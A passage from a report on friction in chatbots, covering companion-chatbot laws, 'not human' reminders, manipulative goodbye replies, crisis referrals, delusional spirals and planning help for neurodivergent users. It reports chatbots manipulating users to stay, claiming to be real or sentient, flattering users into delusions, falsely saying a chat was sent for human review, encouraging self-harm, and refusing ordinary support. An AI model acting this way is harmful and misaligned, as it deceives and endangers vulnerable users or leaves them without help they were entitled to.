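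China's measures took effect on 15 July 2026, after five government bodies issued them in April, according to Latham & Watkins. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer continuing emotional interaction, according to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the earlier draft as targeting addiction and other psychological harms. That draft called for the two-hour alert and an accessible way to exit, according to Rahmat Lim's *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, but the final measures may differ on both.

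Lawmakers in both US states proposed further rules in January 2026. *SB 300 (Padilla)* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2026) describes a bill that would tighten the rules on sexual content for minors and specify that the duties towards minors, including the three-hour notice, apply when a company has actual knowledge that a user is a minor. The committee mentions another California law that requires app developers to ask the operating system or app store for a signal of the user's age range, and treats developers who receive the signal as knowing that range. There should then be fewer teenagers whose age companies can say they don't know. In New York, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) would ban certain features for minors.

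### The case for interrupting people

Alex Bores, a member of New York's Assembly, accepts that people already know they are talking to software, which is an obvious objection to the notices. But in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), he argues that people "start to treat it like it is a human", and that a reminder interrupts the process by which they become attached. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, similarly lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use".

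On this account, the notice works like a microboundary. The user knows the chatbot isn't human but isn't thinking about it, much as the student who drifts onto Facebook isn't thinking about the essay. The phone studies give this idea some support, since a plain pop-up got many people to stop scrolling within seconds.

Karen Shen, who led a study of people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots, says in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that some users don't realise chatbots aren't real. Shen and colleagues think reminders within the chat could help, though their study analysed Reddit posts and didn't test any reminders. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) cites press reports about a Belgian man who came to believe a chatbot called Eliza was a real person and later died by suicide.

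Companion chatbots can encourage the belief that they are real. In the interviews by Chen and Hiniker, one participant's companion insisted that its existence was "simply the truth". Another participant asked a companion whether it would recognise her if it came into the real world. It said it would find her right away, and she concluded that "he probably really did love me". A plain notice from the company would at least contradict such claims.

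The case is stronger for children, who may find it harder to stop and are more likely to take a character's claims literally. The notices also take only a moment to dismiss and don't block anything. They could be worth having even if they helped only a few people, as long as they did no harm.

When trade groups said that few people would mistake a general-purpose chatbot for a human, the Assembly committee replied that the bill was about harmful emotional relationships, not deception. But a notice that a chatbot isn't human is a remedy for deception. It helps someone who isn't deceived only if it works the way Bores describes, by breaking the flow of the conversation. In that case the interruption may matter more than the words, and a suggestion to take a break might work as well.

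### Could a reminder make things worse?

In an opinion paper published in February 2026, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that "not human" notices may fail or even backfire. Their argument appears in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and in an interview with Campos-Castillo, *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026). The argument has four steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

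Several studies have found that people who feel close to chatbots already know the chatbots aren't human, and become attached anyway. One man whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". Knowing isn't enough to prevent attachment, but a reminder at a particular moment might still have an effect, because people can know something without having it in mind.

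Next, they argue that knowing a chatbot isn't human can strengthen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they expect no judgment, teasing or gossip, and decades of research show that sharing intimate details makes people feel closer. Both claims have evidence behind them, but it is an inference that a reminder would lead people to confide more. If users already know the chatbot isn't human, the notice gives them no new reason to open up. It could only have that effect by bringing the fact to mind, which is also how Bores expects it to help.

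The third step is that a reminder may hurt. Some users get comfort from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". Laestadius worries that telling isolated people that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel even more alone. Users have reported this sadness, but the claim that a notice would trigger or deepen it is an inference. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) reports an experiment that offers some indirect support. If a label makes a reply less comforting, a notice might do the same. But learning that a message came from an AI is different from being reminded of something one has known for months.

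The last step is the most serious and has the least support. Campos-Castillo suggests that reminding people that a companion can't be reached in this reality might lead some to think of suicide as a way to join it. She points to a young person whose final message expressed such a wish, and to two teenagers who had written repeatedly about "shifting" to another reality. She says it is unclear whether their interest in shifting led to risky chatbot use or whether other distress caused both. None of these accounts describes a reminder prompting the thought. The Belgian case could even count against her suggestion, since the man reportedly believed the chatbot was real and the chatbot encouraged him to join it.

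Both sides are therefore guessing how people react to being reminded of something they already know. A reminder that people barely notice will do little good or harm, while one that affects them strongly could loosen one person's attachment and upset another. Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments. She and Laestadius don't want to abandon reminders, but they call for research on how to word them and when to withhold them.

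The wording of a notice could matter. According to Higley's article, New York's notice also says that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but that phrase isn't in the section of the law that sets out the notices. That section requires only a statement that the user isn't communicating with a human. The longer version would probably hurt users more, because it implies that the companion never cared. A break reminder that doesn't mention what the chatbot is would avoid most of the risks that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe.

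This would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign consenting users of a companion app to a break reminder, a "not human" notice, both or neither, and measure attachment, distress and use over several months. They would need to report results for isolated users separately, because a small average benefit could hide harm to a few. People may stop noticing the reminders, as they do with other prompts, so a trial of a week or two would be too short.

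### Is three hours the right trigger?

Even a harmless and effective reminder helps only if dependent people see it. Under the laws, session length determines who sees one, and it may be a poor guide to who is dependent.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 people in the US aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. The researchers asked how long ago people had started using chatbots, how often they used them, how long a typical session lasted and whether their use had changed. Only frequency and change in use clearly differed between the two groups. The typical dependent user turned to a chatbot several times a day and had increased their use a lot, while the typical user in the other group did so several times a week and had increased it a little.

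Session length may still matter. The researchers tested many possible links at once, so they set a strict threshold to limit chance findings and counted only large differences between the groups. They could have missed a weaker link with session length.

The link with frequency may also come partly from how participants defined dependence. Many described it as using a chatbot constantly or turning to it first, so people who used one often were more likely to call themselves dependent. They also tended to disagree with statements in existing questionnaires on AI dependence, such as that they couldn't bear to lose access. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, the use that the laws mainly address. Milton and colleagues say that their findings don't justify immediate policy changes, but that lawmakers should consider frequency in future.

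Some of the answers do describe the kind of use that worries lawmakers. One participant felt they had to talk to a chatbot to feel better when they had a strong emotion such as anxiety. Someone who does this for five minutes, 20 times a day, spends an hour and 40 minutes with the chatbot and never sees a three-hour notice, though someone who keeps a chatbot open for an afternoon while writing a report might see one.

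Even heavy users of companion apps may rarely chat long enough to see a reminder. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites an estimate that the average Character.AI user spends around two hours a day on the site. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would still finish an hour before the first reminder.

A trigger based on frequency of use would catch the person who keeps asking for reassurance, but also someone who checks in with a chatbot 20 times a day to get through a list of chores. A change in use may be a better signal of trouble, though use would also change when someone starts a new job or discovers that a chatbot is useful.

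### Emotional support that nobody planned

The laws are also written as if people who rely on a chatbot emotionally are using a companion chatbot. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) argues that emotional support more often starts by accident in a general-purpose assistant. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry they are with a colleague and gets a sympathetic reply. The next time, they may come back for sympathy.

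There is reasonable evidence that this happens. Shi and colleagues cite a national survey in which about a quarter of US users said they had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such support makes up about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. In the study by Chen and Hiniker, six of the 16 young adults had their AI romance with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. One of these relationships began when the chatbot ended an essay by thanking "my human partner" and the user asked what it meant. But neither the survey nor the company figures show how many people started with a practical request, so it's hard to say how often support is accidental.

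Shi and colleagues also argue that such experiences change whom people turn to later. They draw on Fang and colleagues' four-week ChatGPT trial, in which participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

| Assigned topics | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Free choice | −5.4% | +9.5% |
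| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably caused at least some of this shift. The shift isn't necessarily harmful. People may have found ChatGPT better at such conversations than they had expected, and the trial detected no significant effect of topic on how much they socialised. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that what people say they prefer may differ from what they do.

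For timed notices, the amount of use matters most. People's preferences shifted after five minutes of conversation a day for 28 days. That adds up to 140 minutes, which is less than the time New York and California allow between two notices.

Shi and colleagues want regulation to follow how a person's use develops. They propose that chatbots warn new users that emotional support may emerge and could make them want to confide in people less. They would also have a chatbot tell users when a conversation moves from a task to emotional support, and limit how much it remembers from one emotional conversation to the next.

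The notice about a change of topic would reach many people that a timer misses, but it would appear just as they begin to talk about something painful. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in emotionally intense conversations and may do less harm in calmer ones. The warning for new users avoids this problem because it comes before anyone is upset, though people may have forgotten it by the time it matters. With a limit on memory, users who depend on the chatbot to know their circumstances would have to explain them again each time.

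### "Before you go"

Exit friction affects people who have already decided to stop. In an audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues, five commercial apps gave manipulative replies to an average of 37% of goodbyes, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, gave none in response to 200 goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges before the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, so the manipulative replies didn't require a long history with the user.

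To find out whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies modelled on those from real apps. Participants could end the conversation with a button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
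|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complaining that it's too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five messages kept people chatting longer than the friendly farewell did. The most effective was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which worked by making people curious. Some of the others made people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time for any of the five.

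The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people replied. In three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of people were polite. One person offered to talk again after eight that evening, even after Jessie had "grabbed" their arm. People seem to follow the manners of human conversation even when they know they are talking to software, which fits the claim that a "not human" notice won't be enough to stop them from responding socially.

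However, even the most effective reply delayed participants by less than a minute and a half, and they had only just met Jessie. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure dependence, so the experiment doesn't show that such replies cause it. The replies might have a stronger effect on someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year, or that person might have learned to ignore them.

Session length didn't matter here either. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint about "one more thing" worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15.

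User complaints are unlikely to make companies drop the hint, the most effective tactic. Another 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and imagined being the user. The pleading and the grabbed arm made them much more likely to say they would leave the app and warn others about it. The hint had no such effect, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that cared only about engagement would therefore have good reason to keep using it.

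Chen and Hiniker's interviews suggest what exit friction can be like in longer relationships. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. Another tried to leave a character that had become possessive, and it threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't real, but the threat left her afraid to try an AI relationship again. A third said her companion would get angry and block her, and that winning it back used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. The study had only 16 participants, some of whom the researchers contacted because they had posted about their experiences, so it can't show how common this is.

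Companies can also add friction to account deletion. UBC News reports that when people try to delete their Character.AI accounts, they see a message that includes "You'll lose everything…the love we shared…and the memories we have together". People should know that deletion will erase their conversations, but Character.AI could tell them that plainly, without appealing to love.

### Should companies remove exit friction first?

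Removing exit friction looks like a safer first step than adding "not human" notices. Nobody has to guess whether someone's use is harmful, because the person has already chosen to stop. People who want to keep talking still can, and those who rely on a chatbot for support don't lose it. Even if removing the friction didn't reduce dependence, people could leave more easily, whereas a notice that failed might also have upset some of them.

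A rule against chatbots pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye is also practical. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them, and a regulator could check other apps much as De Freitas and colleagues did, by sending each one a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies. That is easier than working out when a "continuing" interaction began.

The July 2025 version of California's SB 243 contained a broader rule, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from rewarding users unpredictably or encouraging them to use the service more. The final law contains no such rule. A ban on encouraging use would have been hard to apply, since almost anything that makes a chatbot better might also make people use it more. Pressure after a goodbye is easier to define, though some cases would still be difficult, such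 as "Good luck tomorrow, tell me how it goes", which could be either a kind remark or a way to get the user to come back.

A rule against chatbots trying to keep users from leaving would need an exception, because a goodbye can be a sign that someone is thinking of suicide. The rule would have to let the chatbot respond to that possibility instead of just saying goodbye.

Removing exit friction may also have only small benefits. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, although the share exceeded half in the longest conversations. In the rest, users closed the app without saying goodbye. Removing exit friction also doesn't help someone who never tries to leave. The audit covered companion apps, so it doesn't show whether general-purpose assistants have the same problem.

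Chatbots can also discourage people from leaving even before they think of saying goodbye. The companions in Chen and Hiniker's study ended message after message with another question. A reminder every three hours would have to compete with hundreds of these questions. A chatbot that sometimes let a conversation end naturally might give people more chances to stop than a timer does, without anyone having to tell them that their companion isn't human.

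## What happens when a chatbot holds back from someone in distress?

A chatbot can hold back from someone in distress by sending them to a crisis line, refusing to continue or becoming colder. Some people feel rejected when a chatbot refuses or its personality changes, and they may have nobody else to turn to at that moment. But constant, agreeable conversation has also reinforced some people's delusions, so a chatbot sometimes needs to interrupt. The value of an interruption probably depends on whether it leads to better help, and chatbots rarely ask what is keeping someone from getting that help.

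### Why distress makes friction riskier

Distressed people may have less attention and patience for an extra step. Lyngs and colleagues' point that low mood weakens deliberate control suggests this, but there is little direct evidence from people seeking help. The nearest evidence comes from *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), which reports a trial on the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website with 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts. The trial was designed to take less than ten minutes, but 37% of participants closed the page before the end. Distress may not be the reason, since people often abandon online questionnaires, and those who left had similar scores for suicidal thoughts to those who stayed.

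People in distress also need help more urgently. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected 53 first-person accounts of turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. People turned to one because they couldn't get to a professional or were afraid of burdening others. A six-second pause would hardly matter to them, but reaching a daily limit at two in the morning might.

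People might take a pause as rejection, but this is conjecture, because the research is about refusals, not delays. It's plausible because *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people choose chatbots partly to avoid being judged or rejected. A slow reply probably wouldn't feel like rejection, but "Let's take a break" in answer to a confession could.

### Support when nobody else is available

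*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what people get from this support. The researchers interviewed 18 adults in the US who used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health at least once a week, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks. They screened out anyone in acute distress, so the study covers everyday support more than crises.

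Participants valued getting an immediate response. They used chatbots at hours when a therapist was unavailable, and for worries that seemed too small to bring to a friend. One participant started by asking a chatbot questions meant for friends who were busy.

Other help was often out of reach. One participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. Others had lost their therapist when they moved or changed jobs, and moving had often separated them from friends too. Some had people to talk to but didn't want to wear them out. One felt judged by real people even while believing that they weren't judging.

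Most participants had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations, much as Shi and colleagues describe. They kept returning because the support was quick, cheap and free of judgment, and because the chatbots agreed with them and kept asking questions. One participant told a chatbot to stop, but it still sent the last message. Many knew the risks and carried on because they had no good alternative. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through."

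Some of this use was harmful. One participant who had been talking to a chatbot for hours at a time noticed something like withdrawal after cutting back. Another said that a chatbot's questions "really made me spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem.

Vecchione and colleagues want companies to build in friction, such as slowing down conversations that become long or repetitive and helping users keep to stopping points they have set. They also argue that warnings do little for people who already know the risks and lack other options. The same objection applies to slowing down a conversation, because that doesn't give the user access to a therapist either. Stopping points are easier to defend because users choose them.

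### After someone says no to a helpline

A referral adds help without friction if the chatbot gives someone the number of a crisis line and keeps talking. The referral becomes friction if it replaces the conversation or is repeated in every reply.

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the user refuses such help. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. In each, the simulated user began by expressing a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide or some intent to act. Whenever a chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking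 to you," and then changed the subject to medieval history.

The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly always named a specific service. They differed widely in how long they kept repeating the recommendation once the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped it after one refusal, persisting through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it through all ten, with an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Nepal and colleagues compared two versions of five of the chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent every time.

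When users refused a referral, most chatbots offered more conversation instead. All but the three that persisted most with the referral did so in at least 82% of their replies to refusals. The sooner a chatbot dropped the referral, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support. Claude Opus 5, for example, answered one refusal with "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

Some chatbots still asked about the user's safety after dropping the referral. Claude Opus 5 did so in that same reply, and the four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply at this stage. Gemini 3.7 Flash brought up outside help again in 99% of conversations after the change of subject, but asked about the user's safety in fewer than 1% of its replies there. GPT-5.6 Luna did both. It kept suggesting outside help through eight refusals on average, and it asked about safety in 91% of its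 replies after the change of subject.

Chatbots were only slightly more persistent, with an average of 1.3 more refusals, when the user had expressed an intent to act than when the user had expressed a passive wish to be dead. But they were much more likely to return to the referral later.

Nepal and colleagues think it is hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they leave open how persistent a chatbot should be. They can't determine this from their study because no real person read the replies, and someone might accept help at the third mention or close the app. They also tested the models without the instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps.

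A clearer failing is that only 2% of the 8,818 replies urging outside help asked why the user didn't want it. People often have reasons not to follow a referral. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* describes a study of callers to the US suicide prevention lifeline in which only 44% of those referred to mental health care went on to use it. The main barriers were attitudes, money and problems with access.

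Interviews in *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) show how much a person's circumstances matter. One woman avoided 988, the US crisis line, because it had once checked her location and she feared that a call could bring the police to her home. A man who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre came to think that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help.

ResourceBot, which Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, uses simple if-then rules to respond to people's reasons for not using crisis services. But the Dutch trial suggests that addressing someone's reason may not be enough to get them to contact a helpline. Everyone in the trial gave a reason for not wanting to talk to the helpline, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half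 then got a message that addressed their reason, and half got general advice. Of those who finished, 33% of the tailored-message group and 36% of the general-advice group clicked through to the helpline, which is not a significant difference. The tailored message did make people say they were slightly more likely to get in touch later.

Both figures are surprisingly high. Normally, fewer than 10% of people who take the website's self-test for suicidal thoughts go on to the page about contacting the helpline. People who volunteer for a trial may be more willing to seek help. But the trial also ended with two buttons, one of which led straight to the helpline, and that may have mattered more than the wording of the message. If so, easy access matters as much for a helpline as for a chatbot.

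### Refusing to talk about it

A refusal goes further than a referral because the chatbot won't discuss what the person came to talk about. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53.

Several users described refusals as a withdrawal of support. One felt ashamed when a chatbot told her she was bringing up something inappropriate. Another mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side, and he wondered what would happen to the information he had shared. The woman who had felt ashamed came to prefer blunt refusals to gentler ones that steer the conversation elsewhere, because she could at least tell what was happening.

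The survey results were milder. Participants rated examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. Users gave them an average of 3.6 and professionals 4.1. Across both groups, people expected the longer-term effects to be better (4.1) than those in the first few hours (3.5). The researchers had taken most of the examples from news reports and Reddit discussions of bad experiences, so a fairer selection might have scored higher. The study collected opinions about the effects of refusals but didn't measure those effects.

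The professionals generally wanted chatbots to refer people in crisis to humans, though one thought a referral might feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the harm from a sudden cutoff "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue from counselling theory and users' reports, and have no data on how often it happens. They propose that a chatbot instead acknowledge the person's feelings, explain its limits, offer two to four safe options and help plan the next step. Nobody has tested this sequence, and someone with little patience left could leave before reaching the options, so it would be sensible to give the helpline number early.

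### When a familiar chatbot changes

A chatbot can also hold back from all its users at once, after an update that makes it colder or stops it from discussing certain things. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a Harvard-led study of two such updates. Julian De Freitas, who also led the audit of companion apps' goodbyes, and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after.

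| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The company removed erotic roleplay | OpenAI introduced GPT-5, reportedly colder than GPT-4o |
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". But the percentages are of posts, not people, and upset users may post more. A post that mentions depression also doesn't mean the user has been diagnosed with it. Reddit users are probably more committed than most users, and De Freitas suspects that some of those who reacted strongly had fewer friends offline. The study is therefore good evidence that some people grieve after an update, but not of how many do.

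OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, but negative posts still rose, though less than they did for Replika. The warning may explain the smaller rise, but so may the fact that Replika's users were more likely to be in an intimate relationship with their chatbot.

Having a choice might make losing a chatbot easier. In posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found more signs of closure among people who had ended the relationship themselves. But these people may have been ready to leave anyway. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* describes a study of users protesting about the loss of GPT-4o. Demands for rights were more likely in posts that presented the switch as forced, but expressions of grief were not. Giving users a choice may therefore do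 more to prevent anger than sadness.

### When agreement does harm

OpenAI also had a good reason to make ChatGPT less agreeable. GPT-5 was reportedly less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter users and go along with their beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish ideas. The paper's model shows that this could happen even to someone who weighed evidence perfectly. Sycophantic chatbots often make up evidence for what the user already thinks, so careful reasoning isn't a complete defence.

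*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses a case in which ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading a man called Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. The transcripts run to more than a million words. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him, so a company might be able to detect conversations like this and step in. When Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it, ChatGPT said it had sent the conversation for human review, which it had no way to do.

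Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, mostly while using GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in only 56% of these cases, and they encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. In such cases, interrupting the conversation would have been better than continuing it.

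The researchers chose these 19 people because they had been harmed, so the results don't show how common such spirals are. The 56% is also hard to compare with the near-perfect first replies that Nepal and colleagues found, because they tested newer models and used scripts in which the user disclosed suicidal thoughts at the start of the conversation.

Newer models haven't entirely solved the problem. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 sometimes calmed a deluded user and avoided claiming to be conscious. But a reviewer said that in one exchange it "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence".

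None of these studies tested whether an interruption would have stopped the spiral. A timer might miss many of the conversations, because half of the ones Moore and colleagues collected had about 14 messages or fewer. The delusions often carried over from one conversation to the next.

### Delay or better help?

Both sides of this argument can be right, because "holding back" covers two things. A pause or a time limit delays the chatbot's help without replacing it, while an intervention gives the person something better, such as contact with a counsellor or friend, or a reason to doubt what they believe.

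A break might have given Brooks time to talk to someone else, but he might equally have returned an hour later to a chatbot that still told him the world depended on him. ChatGPT would have helped him more by disagreeing with him, which takes no longer than agreeing. Similarly, the participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study whose spiral got worse needed a different kind of conversation, which the therapist provided.

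Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts, who considered contact with other people essential in a crisis. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should act as a bridge to that contact by calming the person and making them readier to reach out. This is a reason to continue the conversation while the person looks for help, unless the chatbot is making things worse. It is also a reason to ask what is stopping them from contacting someone. The question adds a little turn-level friction, but the answer could show whether a referral would get them help.

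Some people will have nobody to turn to when a chatbot directs them to human support. The woman who avoided 988 has a disability, and she uses ChatGPT partly to save her energy for the people she can see. Without it, she said, she would be "more alone and more sad". Limiting her use would delay help without giving her anything better.

People who are used to a warm, agreeable chatbot may also feel they have lost a friend when it starts to challenge them. A company could avoid some of that grief by making its chatbot less agreeable from the start, because new users would have no warmer version to lose.

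## What does friction cost people who use chatbots because starting is hard?

Some people open a chatbot because they can't begin a task without help. Friction that might delay most users by a minute could stop these people from doing the task at all. Ma and colleagues nonetheless suggest making autistic users outline a task before a chatbot helps with it, so that they don't lose the ability to plan. Nobody has tested this suggestion, and no study seems to have measured whether chatbots weaken planning skills in autistic people or people with ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder).

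### Handing over the first step

Ma and colleagues used a language model to help find Reddit, X and Tumblr posts from January 2023 to September 2025 in which people who described themselves as autistic discussed using ChatGPT. One user wrote that with ChatGPT "you just dump the input, and it initiates the process for you". Others used it to break down big tasks, set up daily routines or summarise dense texts.

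The researchers sorted the benefits into 239 codes, which are labels for kinds of statement. Fifty-eight codes concerned executive tasks and 45 concerned emotional regulation. The largest group, 86 codes, concerned translating between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating. These are counts of kinds of statement, so they don't measure how many people use ChatGPT for each purpose. Ma and colleagues point out that people who post about ChatGPT are probably more fluent and more comfortable with technology than autistic people in general. Someone who finds writing harder than these posters do would probably find a required outline harder too.

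Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, looked at a wider range of neurodivergent people (those with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia). They searched 61 Reddit communities, found enough material in 27, and analysed 1,653 posts, comments and replies from November 2022 to January 2024. The table shows how often three kinds of use came up.

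| Share of entries about | Autism | Social anxiety | ADHD | Dyslexia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional well-being | 28% | 34% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| Communicating with other people | 35% | 11% | 7% | 13% |
| Work and productivity | 8% | 6% | 26% | 14% |

If these proportions are typical, a required outline would mostly affect people with ADHD, while limits on emotional conversations would mostly affect autistic and socially anxious people. But the last row includes summarising documents and writing job applications, so only part of it is executive support.

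Some of these users could already do the tasks they gave the chatbot. One person with ADHD knew that splitting a task into steps helped, but found it slow to do. Another had an English degree and used AI to adapt job applications because writing each one was draining. These examples come from posts that Carik and colleagues paraphrased to protect people's privacy. Both people had the skill but found it hard work to use each time, and more practice might not change that.

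Other research describes similar needs. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites a study in which neurodivergent people used AI to start tasks, organise their thoughts and cope with fatigue. *Two's a Crowd* (2026) cites interviews with software engineers with ADHD, who had trouble with deadlines, organisation and planning, and tended to promise too much. Their strengths included solving puzzles and thinking ahead, so someone can see where a project should go and still struggle to organise the work.

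### Outline first, help later

Ma and colleagues propose "beneficial friction", in which the chatbot would ask the user to outline the task, guiding them with questions, before it generated anything. They argue that if ChatGPT does all the planning, it removes the "productive struggle" that maintains the user's planning skills. The chatbot then turns from a temporary scaffold into "a permanent prosthetic", and the user might eventually be unable to start anything without it.

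This would be a serious loss because people have to start things all day, often when they can't stop to consult a chatbot. A chatbot service can also go down or become too expensive.

However, loss of planning skill is the researchers' own worry, not one of the three main risks they found in the posts. Users worried that ChatGPT would agree with delusions or obsessive fears about their health, and that it would replace their own way of expressing themselves. They also had ethical objections, such as its effect on the environment, and at least one had stopped using it. Ma and colleagues propose different remedies for the first two risks. The chatbot would switch to checking facts when a wrong answer could be dangerous. It could also add a note explaining that an autistic writer's directness is a sign of honesty, instead of softening the message.

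The closest case to lost planning skill is the user who could no longer send an email without ChatGPT and seems to have lost confidence in their own writing. They had been able to write emails before, so having to write down what they wanted to say might well have helped them.

Friction is less likely to help someone who can't get started. Suppose a person types "I have to do my taxes and I can't start." A chatbot that required an outline would ask what the job involves and what they plan to do first, but they may have turned to the chatbot because they couldn't answer those questions. An ordinary chatbot could tell them to find last year's return and ignore everything else for now. They might not learn much about planning, but they would be more likely to finish their taxes.

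For some people, a chatbot's questions are an obstacle. Carik and colleagues describe an autistic user who found a popular prompt that makes ChatGPT act as a life coach and ask detailed questions. This user's mind goes blank when people ask questions, so they rewrote the prompt and shared the new version. But another user, who has ADHD, shared a prompt that tells ChatGPT to ask for the day's tasks and then help order them, starting with the easiest.

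The second prompt requires much less of the user than an outline would. The user lists their tasks, which the chatbot can't know, and the chatbot helps put them in order. A question about a deadline would be similar. A question about how they intend to divide up the work is harder to answer, because they have to do the planning themselves.

Ma and colleagues want the requirement to be "soft", so perhaps the chatbot would accept "I don't know" and suggest a plan. That would remove most of the objection, but users would also lose most of the practice. Options like those in Microsoft's planning panels would be easier than a blank page, though someone who is overwhelmed would still have to read them and choose.

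### A tool that asks questions and then makes the plan

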